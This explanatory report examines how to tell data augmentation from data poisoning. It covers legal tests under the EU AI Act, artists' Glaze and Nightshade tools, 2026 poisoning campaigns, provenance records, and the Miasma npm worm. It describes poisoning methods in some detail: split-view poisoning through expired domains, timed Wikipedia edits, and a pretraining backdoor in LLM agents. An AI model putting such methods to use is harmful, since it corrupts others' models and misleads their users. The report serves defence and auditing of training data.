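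But data can do harm even when nobody intended it. For example, an engineer's saved projected gradient descent (PGD) copies can ruin a colleague's model if the colleague trains on them without the parent examples. Looser definitions of intent have the opposite problem, because they also cover harmless practices. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026) defines poisoning as deliberately inserting misleading, corrupted or adversarial data to influence how a model learns, which is also what engineers do in adversarial training.

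A buyer may reasonably care more about what the data does to the model than about anyone's motives. The effect test suits such a buyer because they can train one model with the examples and another without them, and compare the two without knowing why the examples were made. The result depends on what they measure, though. If they measure accuracy on ordinary images, adversarial training would usually count as poisoning because it tends to lower that accuracy. Fowl and colleagues' poison would count as augmentation when only a tenth of the training set was clean, since adding it then raised accuracy slightly. The effect test also excuses failed attacks, even though the attacker may try again. A hundred poisoned documents did not give Souly and colleagues a working backdoor, but someone who slips a hundred into a training set may later add 150 more.

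Checking labels takes less compute because it requires no training. It also follows from the definition of augmentation, and it separates a rewritten film review from one with a flipped label. But it misses clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct, and it can't be used on pretraining text, which has no separate labels.

The authority test leaves the decision to whoever runs the training. It is useful because a contract or an approval log can show who agreed to what, whereas motives leave little evidence. The agreement has to be informed. A developer who installs a malicious copy of AugMix has agreed to random image changes, but not to a hidden search for settings that imitate a backdoor. The test fails in the situation *BadNets* warns about, where a customer pays a contractor to train a network and the contractor adds a backdoor. The contractor runs the training and consents to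 the backdoor, so the test has to count the customer's consent too. The test also wrongly treats it as poisoning when a volunteer corrects labels in a public dataset without asking anyone.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies mainly on authority and partly on intent. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change what a system does or how well it works. Technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, starting with "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)".

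A failed attempt still counts because of the word "trying". A careless annotator's mistakes aren't an attack, but another paragraph of the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It's less clear whether sabotage by an employee counts, since an employee may not be a "third party". The sentence about data poisoning doesn't repeat that phrase, so a developer would be unwise to assume that employee sabotage is excluded.

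The Act's preamble uses a narrower term, "malicious third parties", as shown in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, a law firm's copy of the passage. An artist who alters their own pictures to confuse a scraper is unauthorised from the developer's point of view, but many people would not call the artist malicious. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties.

Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act this year, it will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, it will apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply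 by 2 August 2030. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

Article 15 requires developers to make high-risk systems resilient to poisoned data, but it doesn't forbid people from posting altered pictures on their own websites.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

Protective perturbation is the hardest case because the artist controls the picture and the developer controls the training run, so both have a claim to decide.

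The best-known tools come from the University of Chicago. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, set out to stop people from copying an individual artist's style. A mimic could do this by fine-tuning a public image generator on as few as 20 of the artist's works, which took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. During training, a program called a feature extractor, Φ, turns each picture *x* into a list of numbers that describes it. The generator *G* learns to predict those numbers from the caption *s*, so that *G*(*s*) comes close to Φ(*x*). Glaze interferes with this as follows:

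1. The program chooses a target style that differs from the artist's own.
2. It computes a small perturbation δ, called a style cloak, that moves Φ(*x* + δ) towards the features of the target style.
3. The artist posts the cloaked picture, which looks almost unchanged to a person.
4. A mimic downloads cloaked pictures and fine-tunes a generator on them. The generator now learns to match the artist's name to Φ(*x* + δ), so it associates the artist with the wrong style.
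5. When the mimic asks for a picture in the artist's style, the generator produces something recognisably different.

The researchers surveyed more than a thousand people, mostly professional artists. About 93% of the artists rated the protection as successful, and 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the work's value. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online pictures, 87.2% still rated the protection as successful. Artists had good reason to hope the tool worked, but they are also the people best placed to recognise a style.

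*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, perturbs pictures so that a generator trained on them connects the word for a whole subject with the wrong thing. The captions stay correct, but a picture captioned "hat" has features that resemble those of, say, a cake. Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set. Nightshade could corrupt a subject with about 100 pictures, because even a huge training set contains relatively few examples of any one subject. If a billion pictures include 50,000 of hats, then 100 poisoned hat pictures are only 0.00001% of the set but 0.2% of the hat pictures.

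The Nightshade team justifies poisoning mainly by the failure of gentler methods. Developers have ignored opt-out lists, the team told MediaNama (2024), and outsiders can't reliably identify which ones did. According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the team wants to put a "small incremental price" on each piece of data taken without permission, until licensing pictures becomes a sensible alternative. They say they do not aim to break models. Most artists in the Glaze survey shared the concern about permission, and worried less about the existence of AI art than about people scraping their work without consent or payment. More than 95% post their work online and many find customers that way, so keeping it offline would be expensive for them.

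Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's makers, compares it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to stop colleagues stealing it from the office fridge, The Week's *Nightshade* reports. The comparison fits Glaze better, because a Glaze cloak mostly spoils attempts to copy the artist who applied it. If Nightshade corrupts the word "hat" in a generator, it affects everyone who later asks that generator for a hat, including people who took no one's work. The poisoned images may also reach a company that bought the dataset in good faith from somebody else.

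Nightshade doesn't directly protect an artist's own style. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* page advises artists whose style might be mimicked not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone, but to apply Nightshade first and then Glaze. Nightshade therefore helps the individual artist only if it deters developers, who must notice the damage and decide that paying for images is cheaper than filtering out the poisoned ones.

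### What developers and critics reply

OpenAI said it was working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse", according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as Abuse*, but its spokesperson declined to discuss data poisoning directly. A company can object to an attack that hasn't harmed it, so the word "abuse" doesn't show that the tools work, as 80 Level took it to. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), classed artists' use of Nightshade as an "AI hazard" because the technique is designed to disrupt AI systems, though it noted no direct harm to people or property. Some critics liken using Nightshade to illegal hacking, according to Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*.

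Other critics doubt the protection will last. "These are not future-proof tools," Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo told Scientific American in *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works*. Other researchers had already partly defeated Glaze, and neither tool protects pictures that developers have already collected. One illustrator said cloaking a single picture can take hours. Zhao, his colleague Heather Zheng and Kamath agree that protecting artists in the long run will require clearer copyright law.

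Much of the moral disagreement depends on whether scraping is wrong. If it is, the artist is resisting having their work taken, and the developer can avoid the damage by asking permission. If the law allows a developer to train on public pictures, the artist is sabotaging a lawful activity. Even someone who sides with the artists might object to using the same technique on road-sign data, where a model's mistake could injure someone with no part in the dispute.

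### The campaigns of 2026

Newer campaigns have moved away from protecting particular works. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, offers corrupted data that website owners can feed to AI companies' crawlers. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, Futurism reported. According to Red Hot Cyber, they want to damage AI systems because they think the technology is too widespread for regulation to work and that only sabotage can still stop it. Nightshade's makers want developers to pay for data, but Poison Fountain offers no licence, so a developer can't avoid its attack by paying.

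By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement and warned of collateral damage. It isn't clear that Poison Fountain has harmed any commercial model. Its success depends on how many sites take part and how much of the output survives filtering. The people in *Anti-AI in the Wild* disagreed about how much survives. Some businesses now also poison their own content to control how AI systems use it, according to eDiscovery Today.

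Governments and their supporters can use the same route. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the output of certain language models. A developer who downloads the archive gets propaganda, protest and ordinary mistakes together, with no labels to distinguish them.

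Legal opinion on protesters who poison data is unsettled. According to Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), they might face criminal penalties under US or UK computer-misuse laws, and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. A breach seems less likely for an artist who posts on their own site and never accepted those terms. The article adds that even unlawful poisoning could be defensible as civil disobedience if lawful practices cause serious injustice. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that poisoning can manipulate models but finds it hard to see as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

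Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists claims that owners could bring against scrapers, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and violation of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. US computer-fraud law could therefore be used against owners or scrapers. Bick (2024) calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique", but he describes modifying an AI algorithm to secure AI data and programs. That offers little support to someone whose altered pictures end up in another company's model.

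### Five questions to ask about altered examples

No single test can tell augmentation from poisoning, but a buyer can learn much more by combining several. The questions below treat what happened separately from whether it was justified.

1. **Who made the change, and with what authority?** Authority over the data and authority over the training run can belong to different people, so ask about both. If a contractor trains the model, the customer's consent counts too.

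2. **Is the label right?** Show people the altered example without its old label, because a perturbation can change the right answer. For text without labels, check whether the content is true and whether any sample answers are ones the developer would want.

3. **Does the perturbation stay fixed, or does a program renew it?** Fixed perturbations can become a shortcut. If they are fixed, ask for the parent examples and the altered share of each class. Renewal by a trusted adversarial-training program is reassuring, but a malicious augmentation function can also make new changes for every batch.

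4. **Did the maker declare the change, and can somebody else reproduce it?** For a computed perturbation, this requires the parent example, the code, the crafting model, the settings and the random seed, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices. A trusted copy of AugMix run with the recorded seed should produce the same pictures as the saved batch. If it doesn't, someone may have chosen the "random" settings deliberately.

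5. **What changes when somebody trains a model with the examples and another without them?** Keep everything else the same, repeat both runs with several random starts, and measure accuracy in each class as well as robustness to attack. Perturbed images can improve ordinary accuracy while weakening the model against attack, as Liu and colleagues found.

Small differences in the last test may be due to chance. If two models have a true accuracy of about *p* and each faces *n* test examples, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of roughly

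$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two models are each about 92% accurate on 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their accuracies is 0.75 percentage points. For a single class with 1,000 test images, it is 2.4 points. Comparing the models' answers image by image usually narrows the margin, while differences between training runs widen it. The half-clean set in Fowl and colleagues' experiment lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.28 points, so a comparison of accuracies could easily miss the drop.

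Few teams can afford to train a large language model twice, and a smaller trial model may not show the same effect. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* hardly ever worked on the smallest model but often worked on the largest. A tester who didn't know the trigger would not have noticed the backdoor in either model.

What to call the change depends on who approved it and why it was made. It is augmentation if the people responsible for the model agreed to it, knew what it did and used correct labels. It is poisoning if someone made it to steer the model in a way those people had not agreed to, even if the attempt failed. If nobody meant to steer the model that way, it is an error. The business-skills dataset was an error, and so are the engineer's saved PGD copies when a colleague misuses them. The other answers help show how risky the data is and whether to believe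 the maker's account. When nobody can establish who made a change, correct labels and normal accuracy are not enough to clear it, because a clean-label backdoor has both.

| Case | Who, and with what authority | Label right? | Fixed or renewed? | Declared and reproducible? | Effect of training with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house adversarial training | Own engineers, with approval | Yes, if the budget is small enough | Renewed | Yes, if they log code, settings and seeds | More robust, often less accurate on clean inputs | Augmentation |
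| Bought set of pre-perturbed images | Vendor, under contract | Usually looks right | Fixed | Depends on the vendor | Anything from a small gain to collapse | Open until the vendor supplies parents and method |
| Counterfactual reviews | Editors whom the developer hired | Yes, after checking | Fixed | Declared; reviewers can compare each pair | Better on rewritten reviews | Augmentation |
| Careless annotation | Annotator whom the developer hired | Often not | Fixed | No | Often a small loss, larger in small classes | Error |
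| Scraped protected artwork | Artist, with authority over the picture only | Yes | Fixed | Rarely | Wrong style or wrong subject | Poisoning, but disputed |
| Dataset marked by its owner | Owner, before release | Depends on the method | Fixed | Owner may disclose the mark but keep details secret | A trace that the owner can recognise | Disputed |
| Undeclared augmentation function | Outside programmer; developer ran it unknowingly | Sometimes | Usually renewed | No | Possible backdoor, sometimes with little loss of accuracy | Poisoning if it hides a purpose; otherwise open |

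### Verdicts that remain disputed

Protected artwork is the most contentious case. Nightshade meets the definition of poisoning, and its makers use the word in their paper's subtitle. Glaze also meets it when a mimic trains on cloaked pictures, because the artist wants the mimic's model to learn the wrong style. Many artists would reject the word for Glaze, since it suggests wrongdoing by the person whose work was taken. But calling the pictures poisoned only describes what they do to a model, not whether the artist was entitled to alter them or the scraper was entitled to use them. Whoever was in the right, a buyer who finds such pictures should leave them out or pay the artist for clean originals.

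Some owners mark their datasets so that they can later recognise models trained on them, which raises a similar dispute with less at stake. A developer who accepts a licence that discloses the mark has consented to it. If the owner hides the mark, the developer's model acquires a planted behaviour without consent, however reasonable the owner's wish to catch unlicensed use. Someone who judges by intent or effect might excuse a hidden mark that does no damage, but someone who judges by authority would not.

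People also disagree somewhat about how to classify careless annotation. An annotator who clicks at random to finish sooner knows that many labels will be wrong but is not trying to change the model's behavior. This counts as an error under the procedure above, although an employer may reasonably treat it as fraud, and anyone who judges by effect alone could call it poisoning.

The cases of the bought images and the undeclared function are unresolved for a different reason, which is missing evidence. Even people who agree on every definition could disagree about them until someone produces the parent examples, the code and the name of whoever ran it.

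## Recording where data came from and what was done to it

Settling a case like the bought images requires a record, written when the images were made, of each image's parent example, the code that produced it and who ran the code. Without one, an engineer may remember a year later that a folder holds projected gradient descent (PGD) copies, but not which of six saved models they used to make them.

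The table shows a complete provenance record for one perturbed photograph from the tomato-sorting line. All the details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | tomato-4817-p1.png, hash 5d41…c9e2 | Detect any later change to the file |
| Parent example | tomato-4817.png, hash b07a…41f8 | Compare the two pictures |
| Source of parent | Camera 3, packing line, Farm A | Ask the farm, or look for a scratched lens |
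| Time of collection | 2 March 2026, 09:14 UTC | Match it against the camera's log |
| Licence | Contract 118: training allowed, resale not | Check permission |
| Label | "Ripe", copied from parent | Compare it with the picture |
| Annotators | 12 and 31, separately, 3 March 2026 | Calculate each annotator's agreement rate |
| Transformation | Untargeted PGD, random start, 10 steps of 2/255 | Repeat the calculation |
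| Perturbation budget | 8/255 for each pixel value | Check that no value moved further |
| Code version | perturb.py, commit 7e3b19c, with library versions | Read and rerun the same code |
| Random seed | 20417 | Reproduce the random start |
| Crafting model | ripeness-v3, ordinary training, hash e86d…027b | Judge how harmful fixed copies could be |
| Generating model | None (a camera took the parent) | Rule out traits passed on by another model |
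| Check of altered copy | Reviewer 8 answered "ripe" without seeing the label, 9 March 2026 | Confirm that the change left the class intact |
| Purpose | Robustness run 52; do not use without parents | Spot misuse |
| Made and signed by | Engineer 7, 10 March 2026 | Know whom to ask |

Other kinds of data need different entries. For a web page, the source is the full address, and the download time matters more because the page may change. For synthetic text, the record should give the exact version of the model that wrote it and that model's base model, since subliminal learning can pass on a model's traits through text that looks unrelated to them. For an agent's trajectory, the sources include every web page and tool output the agent read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in one of them.

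Images perturbed in the same run share their code, budget and crafting model, so one entry can hold those details and each image's own entry can point to it. If the program draws every random start from a single seed, the record also has to give the order in which it processed the images.

Even a complete record may not let a buyer reproduce a file exactly. For training runs, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends recording the type of accelerator chip and the driver versions as well as the data, code and seeds. These details also matter for perturbations, because chips can round numbers differently and PGD uses only the sign of each gradient. When the gradient for a pixel is almost zero, a rounding difference can reverse its sign and move the pixel a full step in the opposite direction. A rerun can therefore produce a file with a different hash even if the record is accurate, so it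 helps to compare the pixel values too.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash function in these records, gives every file a 64-character code. Changing one pixel in an image by one brightness level produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.

A supplier could send a list of hashes with the data, but for a large dataset the list is long, and the buyer has to trust all of it. A Merkle tree condenses the list into a single hash, called the root. The supplier hashes the files, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only the root remains.

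Suppose a toy hash function gives each file a two-digit number, and joins a left hash *a* and a right hash *b* by taking the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*. A supplier sends four files, and one of them changes on the way:

| Part of the tree | Supplier's hash | Buyer's hash |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 12 | 12 |
| File 2 | 47 | 47 |
| File 3 | 83 | 21 |
| File 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Files 1 and 2 | 65 | 65 |
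| Files 3 and 4 | 59 | 73 |
| Root | 08 | 06 |

The buyer hashes the received files and finds that the roots differ. The combined hash for files 1 and 2 matches, so the buyer can ignore that half. The other half doesn't match, and checking the hashes of its two files shows that file 3 has changed. For a million files, the tree has about 20 levels above the files, so after hashing everything once, the buyer can find a single changed file in about 20 such steps.

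The tree also lets a supplier prove that one file belongs to a dataset without showing the others. For the original file 3, the supplier provides two hashes, 30 for file 4 and 65 for the first pair. The buyer combines file 3's hash, 83, with 30 to get 59, then combines 65 with 59 to get 08, which is the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of files.

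Labels need the same protection as files. In the vehicle-sound study, Dahme proposed hashing each recording's identifier, label and files together:

$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}})$$

Here *y* is the label, the two *h* terms are the hashes of the sound file and of the features computed from it, and ‖ means concatenation. If somebody relabels one truck as a car, the root changes and the training program does not start. But the program builds the tree after computing the features, so if an annotator relabelled the truck before then, the root would be valid even though the label was wrong.

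A root is useful only if the buyer knows who it came from, so the supplier signs it. The supplier makes this digital signature by combining the root with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact root. Because the signature no longer matches if the root changes, signing the root covers every file and label below it.

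The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who later changes it sign their revision. It also advises developers to check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

Signatures alone don't stop a supplier from changing the data later and signing it again. To prevent this, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the hashes in an append-only public log before training begins. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that researchers are moving from editable logs towards records of this kind. Some designs put the data, preprocessing scripts, settings and finished weights into one linked structure and store its root on a blockchain. Dahme points out that Git and the public logs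 that browsers use for website certificates are other options.

### Links whose contents change

Missing or unchecked hashes left ten popular image datasets, published as links with captions or names, open to the expired-domain attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call it split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled a list and those who later download from it can see different pictures. They looked up expired domains in 2022 and calculated how many pictures an attacker could control for 1,000 US dollars. The table gives six of the datasets:

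| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share for sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for all ten, from 0.02% to 0.79%. At July 2023 prices, less than 60 dollars a year would have bought 0.01% of any of them. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on their own copy by replacing 1,000 pictures and leaving the captions alone. The model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

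New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000. To see whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the researchers bought some of the domains and counted requests, returning only an error message. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that the attack had already happened, and found none.

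Wikipedia was vulnerable because attackers could predict the timing of its snapshots. The English edition made them on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when Wikipedia would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making a malicious edit just before that moment.

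The researchers made no edits themselves. They estimated 6.5% for the English edition by combining the errors in their predicted times with 18 months of data on how quickly editors reverted changes. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates don't account for limits on how fast one person can edit. Wikipedia would also probably block somebody who vandalised thousands of pages, so a small attack on chosen articles is more realistic.

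### The hashing remedy and what it costs

For split-view poisoning, the remedy is to publish a SHA-256 hash with every link and have the downloader discard any picture that doesn't match. This stops the attack, but it also discards harmless changes. When a website compresses or resizes a picture, the hash changes just as it would if an attacker had replaced it. Carlini and colleagues checked this on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018:

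| Pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the original hash | 1.1 million |

A strict check would discard 62% of the pictures that were still available. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them. But an attacker can compute a perturbation that changes a picture but not its hash, so perceptual hashes offer little protection against the people most likely to attack.

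The same problem arises in a developer's own pipeline when engineers save a perturbed image as a JPEG. This changes the pixel values again, so the image's hash and perturbation budget will no longer match the record. Engineers can avoid this by storing perturbed copies in a lossless format such as PNG and giving any resized version its own entry and hash.

Six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, now come with hashes of their pictures. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper came without hashes. Published hashes may also go unused. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, yet among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

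For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order over a full day, which would protect about 90% of them from a vandal who can't predict the timing. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers reported the problem to Wikipedia, but the NSA's 2025 guidance still described the snapshots as happening at known times. The agency recommends both remedies, along with hash checks for lists of links. For pages crawled from the open web, where nobody has an original to hash, it suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites.

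### What current standards record and omit

No widely used format requires everything in the tomato record. The main instruments were designed for different jobs, from listing a program's components to proving who edited a photograph:

| Instrument | What it covers | What it records or requires | What it omits or leaves optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | Datasets | Licence, creator, publication date and files | File hashes and processing history |
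| SPDX | Software, with newer fields for models and datasets | Components, licences and hashes; a description of how a dataset was collected and prepared | The history of each example |
| CycloneDX | Software, models and datasets | Components, versions, hashes and known ancestors | The history of each example |
| C2PA content credentials | Single media files | Signed account of origin and edits | Training labels; whether the content is true |
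| OpenSSF model signing | Files of a finished model | Signed list of file hashes | What data the developer trained it on |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | Whole datasets | Source, dates, method of collection, licence, consent and intended use | Changes to single examples |
| NSA and allied guidance | An organisation's practice | Hashes, signed revisions and a new entry for each saved altered copy | A file format; legal force |
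| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data for high-risk AI systems | Managing data's origin, collection, labelling and preparation | Hashes, signatures and a record for each example |

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes both as formal standards that are widely adopted for software and have comparable core capabilities. It argues that existing bills of materials don't fully capture AI systems, because a dataset's quality and history directly affect what a model does, and developers keep retraining models on new data. Many software auditors would accept a list that names "tomato photographs, version 3" but doesn't mention that half the pictures are copies perturbed with PGD.

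C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines the technology behind content credentials, which attach signed information to a picture or recording. The NSA recommends them for tracking where media came from, but quotes a warning that they cannot show by themselves whether content is true. An artist could attach an accurate credential to a picture treated with Nightshade. At a later stage, signatures from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, let a user check that nobody has altered a model since its developer signed it, but not whether the developer trained it on poisoned data. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its standards mainly for businesses that buy and share datasets.

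Croissant comes closest to what a buyer of perturbed data needs. MLCommons (2026), the industry group that maintains it, says version 1.1 can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source data and processing steps, and name the people or software responsible. An engineer could use it to link each perturbed tomato to its parent. But MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) doesn't require these links. It strongly recommends but doesn't require a hash for each file in a versioned dataset, and it advises against hashes for files that the publisher expects to update. A buyer who wants to train on a live dataset should therefore save a copy and hash that. Hashes that are provided also need checking, because in the specification's opening example both values labelled as SHA-256 have 32 characters, half the correct length.

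Croissant is also the dataset format with the clearest evidence of adoption. MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February 2026, and the Open Data Institute, which helped to write version 1.1, reports more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Kaggle and OpenML, two other large repositories, also use it, and Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. These counts are weak evidence that provenance is being recorded, because a repository can generate the metadata automatically from a dataset's existing description, and the metadata will then lack the source if the description does. Neither organisation says how many datasets have a processing history. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections.

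Some developers can't share their data for privacy or legal reasons, which makes any record of it hard to check. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* partly solves this with a fingerprint of 400 hashes, used to estimate how many items two datasets share. In a test on handwritten digits, it estimated the overlap between a full training set and half of it at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%. With an error of that size, the tool can still recognise a familiar dataset, but it couldn't detect 250 poisoned documents among millions. It also counts only identical items, so if somebody perturbed every picture in a dataset, the copy would appear to have nothing in common with the original.

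### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal duty to keep these records. It requires developers who train high-risk AI systems to manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. They must address how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also address how they prepared it, such as by annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment or aggregation. Perturbing images isn't among the article's examples, but it very likely counts as preparation.

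The article also requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. A flipped label is plainly an error, but it is less clear whether clean-label poison counts as one, since each label is right and the harm comes from a pattern across many examples. The duty to resist data poisoning is in Article 15, which is part of the same set of requirements and has the same postponed starting dates.

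A developer could comply with Article 10 by documenting whole datasets, without recording a hash or parent for any example. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a hiring system's data came from one country, but an engineer looking for 48 relabelled trucks would need records of individual examples.

### Valid signatures on malicious files

A valid signature doesn't show that the data was harmless when it was signed, or that the key's rightful owner signed it, no matter how detailed the record is or what format it uses.

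This happened to software developers in June 2026 with a worm called Miasma. Many developers download packages of ready-made code from npm, a public registry. A package can come with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which code repository and build process produced it. Such an attestation is much like a provenance record for a dataset, but the technology is more mature.

Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) reported that on 1 June an attacker published malicious versions of packages that Red Hat maintains for its cloud console. Together the packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. The malicious code ran during installation and stole passwords and access keys, but the attacker's build process had still given the malicious versions valid attestations.

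Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious extension for a code editor. The attacker used the account to put new build instructions in Red Hat's repositories, on temporary branches that bypassed code review. GitHub ran the instructions and confirmed that they came from Red Hat's repositories. The registry accepted the packages because it trusted those repositories. The attacker didn't have to forge a signature, since the attestations were accurate about where the packages came from.

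BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* notes that every trust control in the attack's path passed, and that the attacker never touched the protected main branch. A rule that accepted only packages built from that branch would probably have stopped this version of the attack. So besides checking that an attestation is valid, somebody has to decide in advance which people, branches and build processes it may name, and reject any attestation that names others.

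Red Hat ultimately counted 32 compromised packages, found no products built with them, and closed the incident on 17 June. Beyond Red Hat, Constantin (2026), in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, reported that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after the worm used stolen credentials to plant malware aimed at AI coding agents. Miasma also encrypted itself differently for each infection, so the hash of one malicious copy did not help find the next. The same applies to perturbed pictures, since perturbing each copy with a new random seed gives it a new hash.

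Similar attacks followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported one more compromised package with valid provenance.

An attacker may not need to steal an account to get a poisoned dataset signed. An honest vendor can unknowingly sign clean-label poison, and a hostile annotator can sign wrong labels under their own name. The NSA advises buyers to ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their data is free from known compromised material, but such a certificate can't cover poison that nobody has found yet.

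A bad example is also harder to spot than a bad package. Wiz could see that the malicious packages didn't match their source code and that they contained a large, deliberately obscured program that ran on installation. A poisoned picture of a tomato has no source code to compare it with and contains no program to run. But if the vendor later discovers that it was broken into, a good record makes it much easier for the buyer to remove every example the stolen account signed after the break-in, along with every copy made from those examples.

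## Checking a delivered dataset against its record

Suppose a vendor delivers 100,000 perturbed tomato photographs with their parent images, labels and provenance records. The buyer can test much of the delivery without trusting the vendor, and should start with checks that a program can run on every file.

The program hashes each file and compares the result with the signed hash. If they differ, the file has changed since the vendor signed it, and the buyer should ask for a new copy. The program then fetches each parent example, preferably from the farm or camera that produced it, since a vendor who invents a record can also invent a parent. Next it measures the largest change to any pixel value between the parent *x* and the copy *x*′:

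$$d(x,x') = \max_j |x'_j - x_j|$$

With a declared budget of 8/255, no value should differ by more than eight brightness levels. If both files are PNGs, rounding can't raise the difference to nine, because a change of at most eight levels is still at most eight after rounding. Finally, the program checks that the label follows the declared rule. A projected gradient descent (PGD) copy normally keeps its parent's label, while a counterfactual film review should have the opposite one.

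Four invented results show what these checks can find:

| Photograph | Hash | Largest change | Parent's label | Copy's label | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4817 | Matches | 8 levels | Ripe | Ripe | Passes |
| 4902 | Matches | 23 levels | Ripe | Ripe | Over budget |
| 5077 | Matches | 8 levels | Unripe | Ripe | Breaks the label rule |
| 5120 | Matches | 201 levels | Ripe | Ripe | Probably the wrong parent |

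All four hashes match because the vendor signed the files after the errors were already in them.

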